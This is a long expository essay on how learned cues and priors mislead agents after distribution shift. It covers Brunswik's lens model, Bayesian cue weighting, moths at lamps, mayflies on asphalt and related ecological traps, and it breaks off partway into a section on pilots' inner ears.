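# How learned cues and expectations fail in unfamiliar environments

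## Cues, causes and expectations

Animals, people and trained machines act on properties of the world that they cannot sense directly. A bird can see that a berry is red but has to infer that it is ripe. A driver has to judge the distance to the car ahead from an image on the retina. The agent uses a cue, which it can sense directly, as evidence of a cause, which is the property it needs to know. It also has a prior, which is how probable it considers each possible cause before it uses the present cue. Evolution, experience or training fits the priors and the use of cues to one environment, the agent's home environment. In a different environment, the same inference can mislead the agent even though nothing inside it has broken.

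Edward Tolman, an American psychologist, and Egon Brunswik, a colleague from Vienna, set out the problem in their 1935 paper *The Organism and the Causal Texture of the Environment*. Brunswik had already argued in Vienna, alongside the psychologist Karl Bühler, that knowledge is a gamble on probabilities, according to Science News' *A Maverick Reclaimed*. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that "texture" refers to the way objects and events in an environment are connected, so that one can serve as evidence of another. These connections are loose, since one cause can produce several different cues and several causes can produce the same cue. An organism can infer a distant cause only through such cues, and how well a cue indicates its cause depends on the environment. Dark clouds that look the same might precede rain nine times in ten on one coast and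 one time in three on another.

### The lens model

Brunswik later turned this idea into a diagram, the lens model. It shows rays of light spreading out from an object, passing through a convex lens and converging at a second point. The object represents the cause, the rays represent the cues, and the point where they converge represents the organism's judgement. Fritz Heider, another psychologist in Brunswik's circle, thought of the image first, and Brunswik made it quantitative. Kaufmann and colleagues consider it misleading to credit Brunswik alone.

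Each cue correlates to some degree with the cause, on the environment's side of the lens, and with the judgement, on the organism's side. The correlation with the judgement measures how much the organism uses the cue. Brunswik used the term "achievement" for a third correlation, between the judgement and the true state of the cause. Kenneth Hammond, who extended the model from perception to the study of judgement, applied it in 1955 to ten clinical psychologists. Each estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond correlated these estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test and found a median achievement of 0.47.

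Achievement can be far higher than that, even where the single cues are poor. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, describes a study in which a recorder interrupted a university student during her ordinary days, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. Across the 93 situations that Brunswik analysed, the correlation between real and estimated size, both on a logarithmic scale, was about 0.99. This somewhat overstates her accuracy, because the largest thing she judged was some 100,000 times the size of the smallest, and over such a range a correlation near 1 leaves room for individual errors by a factor of three or four. Still, she judged the size of objects much better than the size of their images on her retina, for which the correlations lay between 0.57 and 0.85.

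To infer an object from its image, a viewer needs to know the object's distance, and the cues to distance are weak. Stanford Seidner, a student of Brunswik's, picked random places in pictures from a popular magazine and compared their real distances with how they looked on the page. Height in the picture correlated with distance at about 0.6, the number of items lying between two points at about 0.4, and brightness at about 0.2. Brunswik expected these values to change considerably, since each rested on 75 instances from 12 pictures. A viewer with many weak cues can combine them and substitute one for another when some are missing, which Brunswik called vicarious functioning. He argued that a well-adjusted organism should rely most on the cues that correlate best with the cause.

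That last condition ties good judgement to a place. A later piece of mathematics, the lens model equation of 1964, makes the tie explicit by splitting achievement into parts that belong to the task and parts that belong to the judge. In its usual form it reads:

achievement = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best linear weighting of the cues predicts the cause in this environment. Rₛ measures how consistently the judge follows their own linear weighting. G is the correlation between the predictions of those two weightings, so it measures how well the judge's habits match the environment. C measures any agreement between what the two weightings leave unexplained. If there is none, the second half of the equation is zero.

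If Rₑ is 0.8, Rₛ is 0.9 and G is 0.95, achievement is about 0.68. Even a perfectly consistent and perfectly matched judge could not get above 0.8. Suppose the judge then moves to a place where the cues predict the cause equally well but with different weights, so that G falls to 0.2. Achievement drops to about 0.14, even though the judge is as consistent as before, with Rₛ still at 0.9.

### Three things called validity

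Brunswik called the correlation between a cue and the distant property it indicates ecological validity. The passages collected in *Brunswik's original lens model* (Wolf, 2005) show that he wanted it calculated from a representative sample of instances, including those in which the cue misleads. When several cues overlap, researchers often replace the simple correlation with the cue's weight in a multiple regression, which predicts the property from all the cues together. The two measures can differ because a cue that correlates well with the property may get a small weight if another cue carries the same information.

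From here on, cue validity means the probability of the cause given the cue, in a stated environment. An uninformative cue has an ecological validity of 0, but its cue validity equals the overall frequency of the cause. For example, if 40% of fruit is ripe and colour carries no information about ripeness, the cue validity of red is 0.4.

Many psychologists now use "ecological validity" to mean how closely a laboratory task resembles everyday life. Brunswik's students objected to this change of meaning, although Brunswik did have a related concern, which he called "representative design". An experimenter who wants to know how well people judge should sample situations as carefully as pollsters sample people. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, gives the underlying rule that results generalise only to the circumstances or objects that the researcher has sampled.

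Brunswik gave an example from the Second World War. Medical examiners tested inductees' depth perception by having them line up two or three rods at equal distance, in a setting that removed nearly every cue to depth except the difference between the two eyes' images. The scores had no appreciable correlation with how well flyers judged depth in tasks such as landing an aeroplane. Brunswik thought nobody should have expected a correlation, because the test and the cockpit had almost no cues in common.

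### Bayes' rule and the weighting of cues

The lens model measures how well an agent does. Probability theory adds an account of what the agent ought to conclude from a cue, and it gives the prior a definite role. Bayes' rule states:

P(cause | cue) = P(cue | cause) × P(cause) ÷ P(cue)

The left-hand side is the cue validity, the probability of the cause given the cue. On the right, P(cue | cause) is how often that cause produces that cue, P(cause) is the prior, and P(cue) is how often the cue occurs overall. In *The 'Bayesian' approach to perception, cognition and disease*, Seriès gives the example of estimating the chance of rain given dark clouds, which requires knowing how often the sky looks dark when rain is on the way and how often it rains at all.

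In a hypothetical orchard, 40% of the fruit is ripe. Of the ripe fruit, 90% looks red, as does 10% of the unripe fruit, and the rest looks green. Among 100 fruits, 36 of the 40 ripe ones and 6 of the 60 unripe ones therefore look red, so a red fruit is ripe with probability 36/42, or about 0.86. A picker who judges red fruit ripe and green fruit unripe is correct about 36 ripe and 54 unripe fruits, or 90% of the total.

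The same calculation is shorter in odds. Before the picker looks at the colour, the odds that a fruit is ripe are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Red is nine times as common among ripe fruit as among unripe fruit (90% against 10%), and multiplying the prior odds by nine gives 18 to 3, or 6 to 1. This form separates the two things the picker has to know about the orchard, which are how common ripe fruit is and how much more often ripe fruit looks red than unripe fruit does.

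Many causes are quantities, such as a weight or a distance, and their cues are noisy readings. Suppose that the prior is a bell curve centred on an expected value with variance σₚ², and that the cue equals the true value plus an error with variance σ꜀², also bell-shaped. Bayes' rule multiplies the two curves together. Each has a squared distance in its exponent, the exponents add, and the sum of two such terms is another of the same kind, so the result is again a bell curve. Its centre lies between the expected value and the cue:

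estimate = w × cue + (1 − w) × expected value, where w = (1/σ꜀²) ÷ (1/σ꜀² + 1/σₚ²)

A cue's reliability is the inverse of the variance of its error. The formula therefore weights the cue by its reliability and the expectation by its precision, which is the inverse of its own variance. Having an expectation helps because the variance of the combined estimate, 1 ÷ (1/σ꜀² + 1/σₚ²), is smaller than that of either the cue or the expectation alone.

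Suppose the picker expects a fruit to weigh 150 grams, with a standard deviation of 20 grams, and one feels like 190 grams. If the hand's error also has a standard deviation of 20 grams, the expectation and the feel count equally, and the best estimate is 170 grams. If the error's standard deviation is 40 grams, the feel counts for only one fifth, and the best estimate is 158 grams.

Two cues combine by the same formula, and experimenters have tested whether people follow it. In a 2002 study described by Seriès, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge the height of an object that they could both see and feel. They first measured how finely people could tell heights apart with each sense alone, and used this to calculate how much weight each sense should get. They then made the seen and felt heights disagree slightly, and added noise to the image in steps. Judgements followed sight when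 the image was clean and moved towards touch as it became noisier, staying close to what the calculated weights predicted. A 2004 study by David Alais and David Burr found much the same when people located a flash of light and a click. Sight dominated when the patch of light was small, and hearing dominated when it was large and blurred.

Despite these results, people are not ideal observers, since, as Seriès points out, they still fail to extract all the information that a scene contains. The experiments test the narrower claim that the brain takes the uncertainty of its own measurements into account. They also change only one part of the problem at a time, in full view of the participant. People can see that an image is noisy, but they have no such sign that an expectation is outdated.

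If the picker moves to an orchard where the fruit weighs 250 grams but keeps the expectation from the old orchard, the estimates are too low. The hand is still right on average, so a typical fruit feels like 250 grams, but the picker estimates 200 grams with the more precise hand and 170 with the less precise one. The error grows as the cue gets worse because the formula gives more weight to the outdated expectation. The weighting minimizes average squared error only where the expected value and the variances in the formula are correct.

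Reliability is also different from validity. A kitchen scale that adds exactly 30 grams to everything counts as perfectly reliable because its error has no variance, but every reading is wrong. An agent that weights cues by reliability alone would trust that scale completely.

### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the home environment and the present one in how often cues and causes occur, separately or together. It helps to sort these shifts by what stays the same, because that determines which part of the picker's knowledge is out of date. Each kind of shift can happen to the red-means-ripe rule.

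In a base-rate shift, the causes become more or less common, but each cause produces its cues as before. Suppose the picker arrives early in the season, when only 5% of the fruit is ripe. Of 100 fruits, an average of 4.5 are now ripe and red, and 9.5 are unripe and red. The rule is still right 90% of the time, yet 68% of the fruit that the picker takes home is unripe. This error is not apparent from the overall accuracy, which includes the many green fruits that the picker rightly leaves on the tree. Accuracy stays at exactly 90% only because the rule is equally accurate on ripe and unripe fruit. Calling every fruit unripe would be right 95% of the time, but the picker would take home no fruit, so which score matters depends on the picker's goal. A picker who knows the new frequency can easily correct for the shift. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by nine gives odds of 9 to 19, or a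 probability of 0.32 that a red fruit is ripe.

A cue-cause shift changes how often a given cause produces a given cue. Suppose 40% of the fruit is ripe, as at home, but the picker now sorts it in a shed under lamps that make 80% of the unripe fruit look red. Since 90% of the ripe fruit also looks red, a red fruit is ripe with probability 0.43. The rule is right 48% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, while calling every fruit unripe would be right 60% of the time. Knowing the correct proportion of ripe fruit does not help, because the picker is wrong about how often unripe fruit looks red. Biologists use the term evolutionary trap for cases where a once useful response to a cue leads an animal to prefer the worse option. In machine learning, a trained system is said to have learned a shortcut when it relies on a cue that predicted the right answer only in training.

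In a covariate shift, the cues become more or less common, but the probability of the cause given the cue stays the same. A trader might select fruit from the home orchard by colour alone, so that 80% of the fruit on a stall is red, compared with 42% in the orchard. The same share of red fruit is ripe, so red keeps its cue validity of 0.86. The picker's accuracy falls from 90% to about 87%, because the stall has more red fruit, which the picker judges correctly slightly less often than green fruit (86% against 93%). No other rule based on colour would do better. Covariate shift can do more damage when it brings in cues, such as purple fruit, that were too rare at home for the agent to learn what they indicate.

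| Environment | Ripe fruit | Red fruit | Red fruit that is ripe | Correlation of red with ripe | Rule is right | Best rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home orchard | 40% | 42% | 86% | 0.79 | 90% | 90% |
| Early season (base-rate shift) | 5% | 14% | 32% | 0.50 | 90% | 95% |
| Under the lamps (cue-cause shift) | 40% | 84% | 43% | 0.13 | 48% | 60% |
| Trader's stall (covariate shift) | 70% | 80% | 86% | 0.69 | 87% | 87% |

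The table also shows why the two measures of a cue need separate names. The cue validity of red is the same at the trader's stall as at home, but Brunswik's measure, the correlation, falls from 0.79 to 0.69 only because the stall has a different mixture of fruit.

The shed and the stall are hard to tell apart for a picker who sees only colours, because 84% of the fruit looks red in the shed and 80% in the stall. The picker would expect the rule learned in the home orchard to be right about 87% of the time in both places, which is correct for the stall, but the true figure for the shed is 48%. A change in how often a cue occurs can thus show that something is different without showing whether the difference matters. To find that out, the picker has to cut some fruit open or know how the lighting was arranged. For the same reason, mathematical bounds on the error in a new environment have to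 assume something about what has stayed fixed.

In practice, the three shifts often occur together. A new orchard may have less ripe fruit, a different variety and different light, and a drop in the picker's accuracy would not show how much each contributed.

### Error without malfunction

Brunswik distinguished two sources of imperfect judgement. In a passage that Kaufmann and colleagues reproduce, he grants that some of it may come from "the organism as an imperfect machine", but he thinks more comes from the unreliable relations between objects and cues outside the organism. The home orchard already produces errors of the second kind. Six of its 42 red fruits are unripe, and a picker with perfect eyesight and arithmetic will take them along with the rest, because the best rule available there still makes those mistakes. A shift in environment produces mistakes that the rule did not make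 at home, and the picker can keep making them even though their skill has not declined.

Two pickers both score 48% and make their mistakes on the same kind of fruit. One works in the home orchard in daylight and has an eye disease that makes 80% of unripe fruit look red. The other has healthy eyes and works in the shed under the lamps. The first would still score 48% in another orchard with the same fruit and light, but the second returns to 90% outdoors. An examination of the second picker's eyes and reasoning would find no defect, because they work the same way under the lamps as in the orchard. The lamps change how often unripe fruit looks red, which can be measured only in the shed.

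## Insects at lamps and on asphalt

A moth circling a lamp is in much the same position as the healthy picker in the shed. Its eyes and wings work, and it would fly off normally if someone switched the lamp off. People have trapped insects with lights since at least Roman times and have proposed many explanations for why this works. For most of that time they had no record of how insects fly near a lamp, because the available cameras could not track a small, fast animal in three dimensions in the dark.

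### The dorsal light response

A flying insect needs to know which way is up. Its wings push it in the direction its back faces, and slightly forwards, so an insect that has rolled onto its side accelerates sideways and loses height. Gravity is hard to sense directly in flight. During slow hovering, the pull of a dangling leg shows which way is down, but in a fast turn the insect's own acceleration masks that signal. Most of the other senses insects use to stay level measure how fast the body is rotating, not its orientation. Large insects such as dragonflies and butterflies can glide, which helps keep them upright, but small ones such as flies cannot.

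Flying insects can use light to tell which way is up. For as long as insects have flown, the sky has usually been the brightest part of their surroundings, even at night, and particularly in violet and ultraviolet light. Most flying insects turn their backs towards the brightest region they can see, a reflex called the dorsal light response. The direction of the brightest region is the cue, and the direction of "up" is the cause. (People rely on a related assumption, that light comes from above, when they infer shape from shading.) A lamp produces a cue-cause shift because the brightest region may now be beside or below the insect, while the direction of "up" is unchanged.

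Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, tested whether this reflex could explain how insects behave at lamps. They filmed wild insects at night in Costa Rica with two high-speed cameras and infrared light, which the insects did not react to. They saw three unusual flight patterns, all of which the reflex explains.

An insect passing beside a lamp rolls its back towards it. Part of its lift then points at the lamp and bends its path into an orbit, much as banking turns an aeroplane. An insect flying away from the lamp has the light behind it, so turning its back to the light tips its head up. It climbs steeply, slows down and stalls. An insect crossing above the lamp flips upside down, so its lift points downwards and it dives. Insects that ended up below the lamp often righted themselves, climbed above it and flipped over again.

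| Lighting | Videos | With an orbit | With a stall | With an inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lamp | 41 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ultraviolet bulb pointing down | 125 | 96 | 82 | 83 |
| Ultraviolet bulb pointing up | 83 | 16 | 38 | 44 |
| Ultraviolet tube, hung upright | 127 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| White sheet on the ground, lit from above | 46 | 0 | 1 | 42 |
| White sheet overhead, lit from below | 55 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

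The 477 videos cover ten insect orders, though most show moths or butterflies, and half last less than two seconds. To compare light from below with light from above, the researchers used an ultraviolet lamp to light a white sheet, which gave off a broad glow. When the glow came from below, insects flipped over in 42 of 46 videos. When it came from above, as it does from the sky, 47 of 55 videos showed none of the three patterns, and the insects flew along under the sheet without gathering at the lamp. The researchers classified the flights by eye, which they concede is somewhat subjective, and one video could show several patterns, but the difference between the two arrangements is too large for this to matter much.

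The insects also took more winding paths around a bare lamp than under the lit sheet. The median ratio of path length to the straight-line distance between start and end was 3.21 around the lamp and 1.21 under the sheet, with 56 flights in each group. A perfectly straight path has a ratio of 1.

To measure how the insects held their bodies, the team glued tiny frames with reflective markers to the backs of dragonflies and moths and tracked them by infrared in a tent two metres across. They calculated an index that is 1 when the back tilts straight towards the lamp and −1 when it tilts straight away. Around a lamp, the index was between 0.79 and 0.84 in all four groups: common darter and migrant hawker dragonflies, yellow underwing moths and atlas moths. For the common darter, it fell from 0.84 to 0.17 when the lamp was off. The insects also banked more steeply near a lamp than under a diffuse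 ceiling of light. The median bank angle rose from 14° to 48° in yellow underwings and from 12° to 44° in common darters. The larger migrant hawkers and atlas moths reached only about 30°.

Finally, the team simulated an insect whose wings push in a fixed direction relative to its body and which reflexively tilts its back towards a lamp. With identical settings, the simulated insect orbited, stalled or flipped over depending on where it started. In 300 five-second runs with randomised settings, simulated insects with the tilting reflex on average neither approached the lamp nor left it, while those without it moved away at a median of 1.85 metres per second. The reflex is therefore enough to hold an insect near a lamp, even if the insect is not attracted to light.

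### What the flight paths rule out

The best-known alternative explanation is that insects use the moon as a compass. The moon is so far away that an insect can fly straight by keeping it at a constant angle, but doing the same with a nearby lamp makes the insect fly in a spiral. On this theory, an insect with the lamp on its right should keep it there. Fabian and colleagues set up two ultraviolet lamps, waited until a wild insect was circling under one of them, and then switched to the other. In 37 of 70 videos the insect went on to circle the second lamp, and in 25 of those it circled in the opposite direction, with the lamp on its other side. Many of these insects were butterflies, which do not normally navigate by the moon. But owlet moths, most of which fly at night, also changed direction in 9 of 12 videos. A faulty compass would not explain why insects stall or why they flip over above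 a lamp.

Insects mostly flew at right angles to the lamp, both outdoors and in the tent. They should have flown straight at it if, as another theory holds, they fly towards light to escape, the way they might head for a gap in the foliage. Heat cannot be the attraction, because LED lamps give off hardly any infrared and still trap insects in vast numbers. The regularity of the three patterns counts against some researchers' proposal that lamps blind insects whose eyes have adapted to the dark, since blinded insects should fly haphazardly.

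All these results concern the last few metres. The outdoor cameras covered a space about two metres wide, and the study did not test whether lamps attract insects from far away. Fabian and colleagues know of only one experiment that tracked moths to a lamp over a long distance, in which 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres away ended their flight at the lamp. That result is consistent with lamps mainly catching insects already passing by, but one experiment is weak evidence, and lamps might still disturb the compass of insects navigating further away.

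A few insects were unaffected. The team put small insects from 13 families in a clear tank and lit it with ultraviolet light from above or below. When the light came from below, vinegar flies, the fruit flies used in genetics laboratories, flew normally, but all the others tipped over and crashed soon after take-off. Neither small size nor the gyroscope-like organs that flies have in place of hind wings can explain the difference, because other small insects, including other flies, crashed. Fabian and colleagues suggest that some species may rely less on light to find the vertical, though they do not know why. Under the weighting formula in the previous section, an insect with another precise cue to the vertical should give light less weight, so a lamp would mislead it less.

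Three oleander hawkmoths made 71 flights in the laboratory with no sign of disturbance (tilt index 0.24), yet lamps readily trap this species outdoors. A moth's response may therefore depend on what it is doing or on the colour of the lamp. Colour did affect the flies in the tank, none of which crashed when the light from below came from a white LED.

The sky overhead was never a perfect cue, because the brightest region is off to one side at dawn, at the edge of a forest, or when the moon is low. Nobody yet understands why the reflex does not misdirect insects in these cases, or why they do not circle the moon. Their eyes may adapt locally to a bright patch. Whatever the reason, insects seem to have some protection against misleading lights in their home environment, but it does not extend to a lamp a metre away.

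### Mayflies on dry roads

An insect trapped at a lamp can still escape. Insects orbiting in still air, for example, dispersed when a gust came up. But a female mayfly that lays her eggs in the wrong place cannot try again. Mayflies spend most of their lives in water as larvae, emerge as winged adults, mate in swarms at dusk and die within a day or two. In some species, a female carries a single packet of 6,000 to 9,000 eggs.

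Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, studied six mayfly species at a mountain creek near Budapest. A road runs beside the creek, in places one to five metres away. Every year mayflies swarmed and mated above the road and laid their eggs on it, and all the eggs died. The females were laying on completely dry asphalt, and mayflies do not normally lay eggs on their landmarks. These facts count against entomologists' earlier explanations, which were that wet asphalt shines like water or that the road served as a landmark for the swarm.

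The three researchers suspected that the mayflies were responding to polarised light. Light from the sky vibrates in many directions at right angles to its path. A smooth, level surface reflects the horizontal vibrations better than the others, so the reflected light is horizontally polarised. The effect is strongest at an angle of about 53° from the vertical for water and 57.5° for asphalt. People cannot normally see this polarisation, but many water insects can. In nature, water is almost the only large, level surface that produces it.

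To test this, the researchers laid one-by-two-metre sheets of different materials on the road and repeatedly counted the mayflies that landed on a ten-centimetre square of each sheet in 30 seconds. On one evening in May 1996, 14 of these counts totalled 530 *Rhithrogena semicolorata* mayflies on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. The two plastics were the same material and presumably smelled the same, and a separate check found no temperature differences between the sheets. If the mayflies had simply been attracted to bright surfaces, they would have chosen the foil or the white plastic.

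The mayflies were not attracted to darkness either. Matt black cloth is about as dark as the black plastic but hardly polarises light. On another evening a year later, 24 counts totalled 651 mayflies on the plastic and 29 on the cloth. Ten counts with a slightly shiny black cloth, which polarised light somewhat more, totalled 217 on the plastic and 38 on the cloth.

| Surface | Brightness (foil = 100) | Degree of polarisation | Response of the mayflies |
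|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23 | 55% | Swarmed and laid eggs |
| Dry asphalt | 26 | 31% | Swarmed and laid eggs |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18 | 15% | A few landed |
| Matt black cloth | 24 | 9% | Hardly any landed |
| Shiny white plastic | 98 | 8% | Hardly any landed |
| Matt white cloth | 100 | 3% | Hardly any landed |
| Aluminium foil | 100 | 3% | Hardly any landed |

Further tests supported the same conclusion. When the researchers slowly carried the black plastic along, keeping it level, the swarm followed. When they held it upright, so that the light it reflected was no longer horizontally polarised, the mayflies ignored it. Mayflies netted above the black plastic flew back to it if released on another material, but behaved as they had before if released on a second sheet of black plastic.

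These experiments are strong evidence that mayflies identify water by its polarised reflection, but less direct evidence that they prefer a road to a creek. All the test sheets lay on the road, so the experiments did not compare asphalt with water under controlled conditions. Kriska and colleagues infer the preference from optics. Ripples disturb the creek's reflection, and vertically polarised light from beneath the surface partly cancels its polarisation, whereas asphalt absorbs the light it does not reflect. Trees also shade much of the creek, and mayflies mate only where they can see open sky. The road therefore produces a stronger and more uniform polarisation cue than the creek.

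Biologists call an artificial cue that provokes a stronger response than the natural one a supernormal stimulus. Attraction in these mayflies increased with the degree of polarisation. In their home environment, a more strongly polarised surface was still water, so selection did not favour an upper limit. An animal with such a rule may prefer an imitation to the natural cue because the rule still applies outside the range of cues in which it evolved.

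Later work suggests that a road can also divert mayflies that have already found the creek. Female *Ephemera danica* fly upstream before laying their eggs. Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues (2017) report in *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light* that females can turn off at a bridge and continue along the asphalt. Lamps and asphalt can also mislead mayflies in combination. At a bridge in Pennsylvania, according to Science News' *Confused mayflies wreak havoc on a Pennsylvania bridge*, street lamps interrupt the path of polarised moonlight that mayflies follow up the river. The lamplight is unpolarised, but after reflecting off the road or a parked car it resembles the river's light, and females drop onto the road, lay their eggs and die.

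### What counts as a trap

Lamps and roads both harm insects, but they are evolutionary traps only if insects choose them over available options in which they would survive or reproduce better. When the options are places to live or breed, ecologists call this an ecological trap. The term "evolutionary trap" also covers choices of mates, food and when to breed.

To show that a habitat is a trap, a researcher has to measure separately which option the animals prefer and how well they do in each. Hale, Colombo and colleagues (2019) did this with an Australian midge in *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*. They released 25 to 30 adults at a time into cages containing dishes of different water and counted the egg masses in each dish after two days. The midges preferred water from wetlands with high levels of metal pollution, which on its own would have suggested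 a trap, but their eggs survived just as well there. The midges partly avoided salty water but still laid some eggs in it. Fewer of those eggs hatched and fewer of the young reached adulthood, which a study of preference alone might have missed.

Hale and colleagues distinguish a severe trap, in which animals prefer the worse option, from an equal-preference trap, in which they have no preference and so choose the worse option too often. The mayflies on the road were in at least an equal-preference trap, since many females laid their eggs on asphalt with the creek a few metres away, and none of those eggs survived. Whether the trap was severe depends on the optical argument.

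A poor habitat is a trap only if animals settle there even though better places are available and stronger rivals are not keeping them out. Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive*, had to check this for red-necked grebes, diving birds that nest on carp ponds in eastern Poland. Some ponds hold year-old fish, the smallest of which are good food for adult grebes arriving in spring. By the time the chicks hatch, these fish are too big for them to swallow and have eaten or driven out much of the other prey, so many broods fail. Other ponds hold newly hatched fish, which offer little food in spring but plenty for chicks later. The birds on the bad ponds did not appear to have been forced there, since they started nesting earlier than the birds on good ponds and some good ponds stood empty every year.

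Animals also make the opposite error and avoid habitat where they would do well, which ecologists call a perceptual trap. It is harder to detect than an ecological trap because there are no dead eggs or starving chicks to count. An empty habitat looks the same whether animals are right or wrong to avoid it, so a researcher would have to find or place some animals there and see how they fare. Greggor, Clayton and colleagues (2014) point out in *Comparative cognition for conservationists* that fear of novelty can similarly keep animals from eating unfamiliar food that would be good for them.

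The Australian jewel beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, is a well-known example of an evolutionary trap, but the example rests on surprisingly little data. Females are large, glossy, golden brown and flightless, and males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for them. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* recounts that in September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males trying to mate with discarded beer bottles near Dongara in Western Australia. They then placed four bottles on open ground. According to passages from their paper quoted in KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and none of the six males they counted left until someone removed it. One male stayed put while ants bit its genitals.

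Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggest that the brown glass and the way its small bumps reflect light resemble a female's pitted wing cases. They offer this as a likely cause but did not test it by varying the bottles, as the Hungarian researchers varied their sheets, or by giving males a choice between a bottle and a female. The beetles plainly made a mistake, and some died as a result, but no one can tell from six males on two bottles how many matings the population lost.

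### A spawning cue in a warming river

Animals also use cues to decide when to breed, and these cues have to predict future conditions. Lake sturgeon, long-lived North American fish, swim up rivers in spring and spawn when the water reaches certain temperatures. The fish that spawn early also wait for a new moon. Their larvae grow in the riverbed for about a month, roughly one lunar cycle, and then drift downstream at night, when other fish eat many of them. Larvae from an early spawning therefore usually drift in darkness, around the next new moon. They are also relatively large because they grew in cold water, and they drift among many insects and other young fish that predators can eat instead.

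If the river warms quickly after spawning, this timing fails. An earlier study found that larvae at an average of 18.3°C were ready to drift 13.5 days sooner than larvae at 15.4°C. That is nearly half a lunar cycle, enough to bring larvae out around the full moon. Larvae that develop in warmer water are also smaller. Even if the temperature and moon phase on the spawning day are the same as before, they no longer indicate the same conditions a month later.

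Riedy, Wassink and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk*, measured how body size, moonlight and the amount of other prey affect the survival of sturgeon larvae. They raised eggs from eight families at 10°C and 18°C, which produced larvae averaging 21.9 and 19.1 millimetres long. In each of 64 trials, they released larvae into an artificial stream with two rock bass, a common predator, and counted the survivors after an hour. The trials combined large or small larvae, darkness or simulated moonlight, and many or few other prey.

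In their fitted model, 69% of large larvae survive in the dark when other prey are plentiful. Moonlight alone reduces this to 43%, and a shortage of other prey alone to 17%. For small larvae under moonlight, survival is 19% when other prey are plentiful and 6% when they are scarce. The effects partly overlap, so body size makes the most difference in moonlight and when other prey are plentiful.

The experiment shows that a mismatch would be harmful, but not that wild sturgeon are already in a trap. That would require evidence that they now spawn at a worse time than others available to them. Records from one population over about two decades show spawning starting earlier on average and at more variable times, which makes a mismatch plausible. However, some rivers may warm less than others, especially those fed by snowmelt. Riedy and colleagues therefore call the species vulnerable to a trap.

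### Why some species are caught and others are not

The simplest reason species respond differently is how closely a new object resembles something that mattered in their home environment. Greggor and colleagues call this cue similarity, and it can help as well as harm. An animal that flees from an unfamiliar predator because it looks like a familiar one benefits from the same kind of generalisation that leads a turtle to swallow plastic. Resemblance also depends on the animal's senses, so dry asphalt can resemble a creek to some insects even though it looks nothing like one to a person.

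Species also differ in what they lose by wrongly refusing. Suppose that a male beetle sees an object that is a female with probability p. Mating with a female is worth b to him, and an attempt on anything else costs him c. Approaching pays if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which is the same as

p > c ÷ (b + c)

If a male beetle gains 20 times as much from a mating as he loses from a wasted attempt, he should approach any object that has more than a 1 in 21 chance of being a female. In the Live Science interview *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Gwynne and Rentz similarly explain that males need little energy to make sperm, so an occasional mistake does them little harm, while females invest far more in reproduction and choose mates more carefully. A male loses little by following a loose rule where few other things look like females. Littered bottles lower the chance that an object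 is a female, and predatory ants make a wasted attempt more dangerous, but he keeps approaching as before because his rule reflects the earlier odds and risks.

The trade-off is different for a female mayfly, who loses all her eggs if she lays them in the wrong place or dies before finding water. She lives only a day or two, and polarised light had always meant water, so she had little to gain from checking further. Some other water insects leave a surface after landing on it and finding it unsuitable, but Kriska and colleagues never saw the six species they studied do this.

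Knowing how animals behave in their usual environment is not enough to predict how they will cope with a change, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid environmental change in games*, show this with a standard model of animals competing for food or territory, in which each contestant either fights or gives way. If the prize is worth 1 and losing a fight costs 2, the population evolves until contestants fight half the time, and the average payoff is 0.25. This could happen because half the animals are born fighters, because every animal fights at random half the time, or because each adjusts its aggression to how valuable the prize looks. If the value of the prize then halves, the average payoff falls to zero in the first two populations but only to 0.19 in the third. If the prize instead becomes more valuable, animals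 in the third population fight more and do worse on average than those that carry on as before.

An animal can learn from a mistake only if it survives it. In Australia, the poisonous cane toad has spread into the range of many predators that take it for ordinary prey. The common planigale, a tiny marsupial, often survives its first toad, feels ill and avoids toads afterwards. The northern quoll, a larger marsupial predator, can learn just as well but attacks toads large enough to kill it. Researchers therefore fed captive quolls small dead toads laced with a drug that causes nausea. After release, the trained quolls avoided live toads and survived.

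Experience can also mislead if the environment keeps changing. Grebes live long enough to learn from a bad year, and Kloskowski found that they do. Birds on bad ponds moved in 33 of 40 cases, compared with 12 of 53 for birds on good ponds. They had often inspected other ponds the summer before, and 25 of the 33 moves were to a pond that had been good that summer. But the fish farmers rotated their stock between seasons, so a good pond one summer could be bad the next. Birds that left a bad pond because of what they had seen and birds that stayed on a good one because it had served them well could both end up in the trap. Relying on the previous summer would have worked on natural lakes, where food supplies change more slowly.

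## Pilots in cloud

People on the ground keep their balance using several cues, including what they see, the pressure under their feet and signals from the inner ear. A pilot who flies into cloud can no longer see the horizon, and the pressure of the seat changes whenever the aircraft turns or speeds up. The inner ear still works, but its signals are better suited to walking and running than to flying.

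### How the inner ear senses motion

Each inner ear has three semicircular canals, which are tubes of fluid that sense rotation. Laurens and Angelaki (2011), in *The functional significance of velocity storage and its dependence on gravity*, compare the fluid to tea in a turning cup. When the head starts to turn, the canal turns with it but the fluid lags behind, which bends a flap and produces a nerve signal. If the turn continues, friction drags the fluid along and the signal fades:

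signal after t seconds of a steady turn ≈ rate of turn × e^(−t/4)

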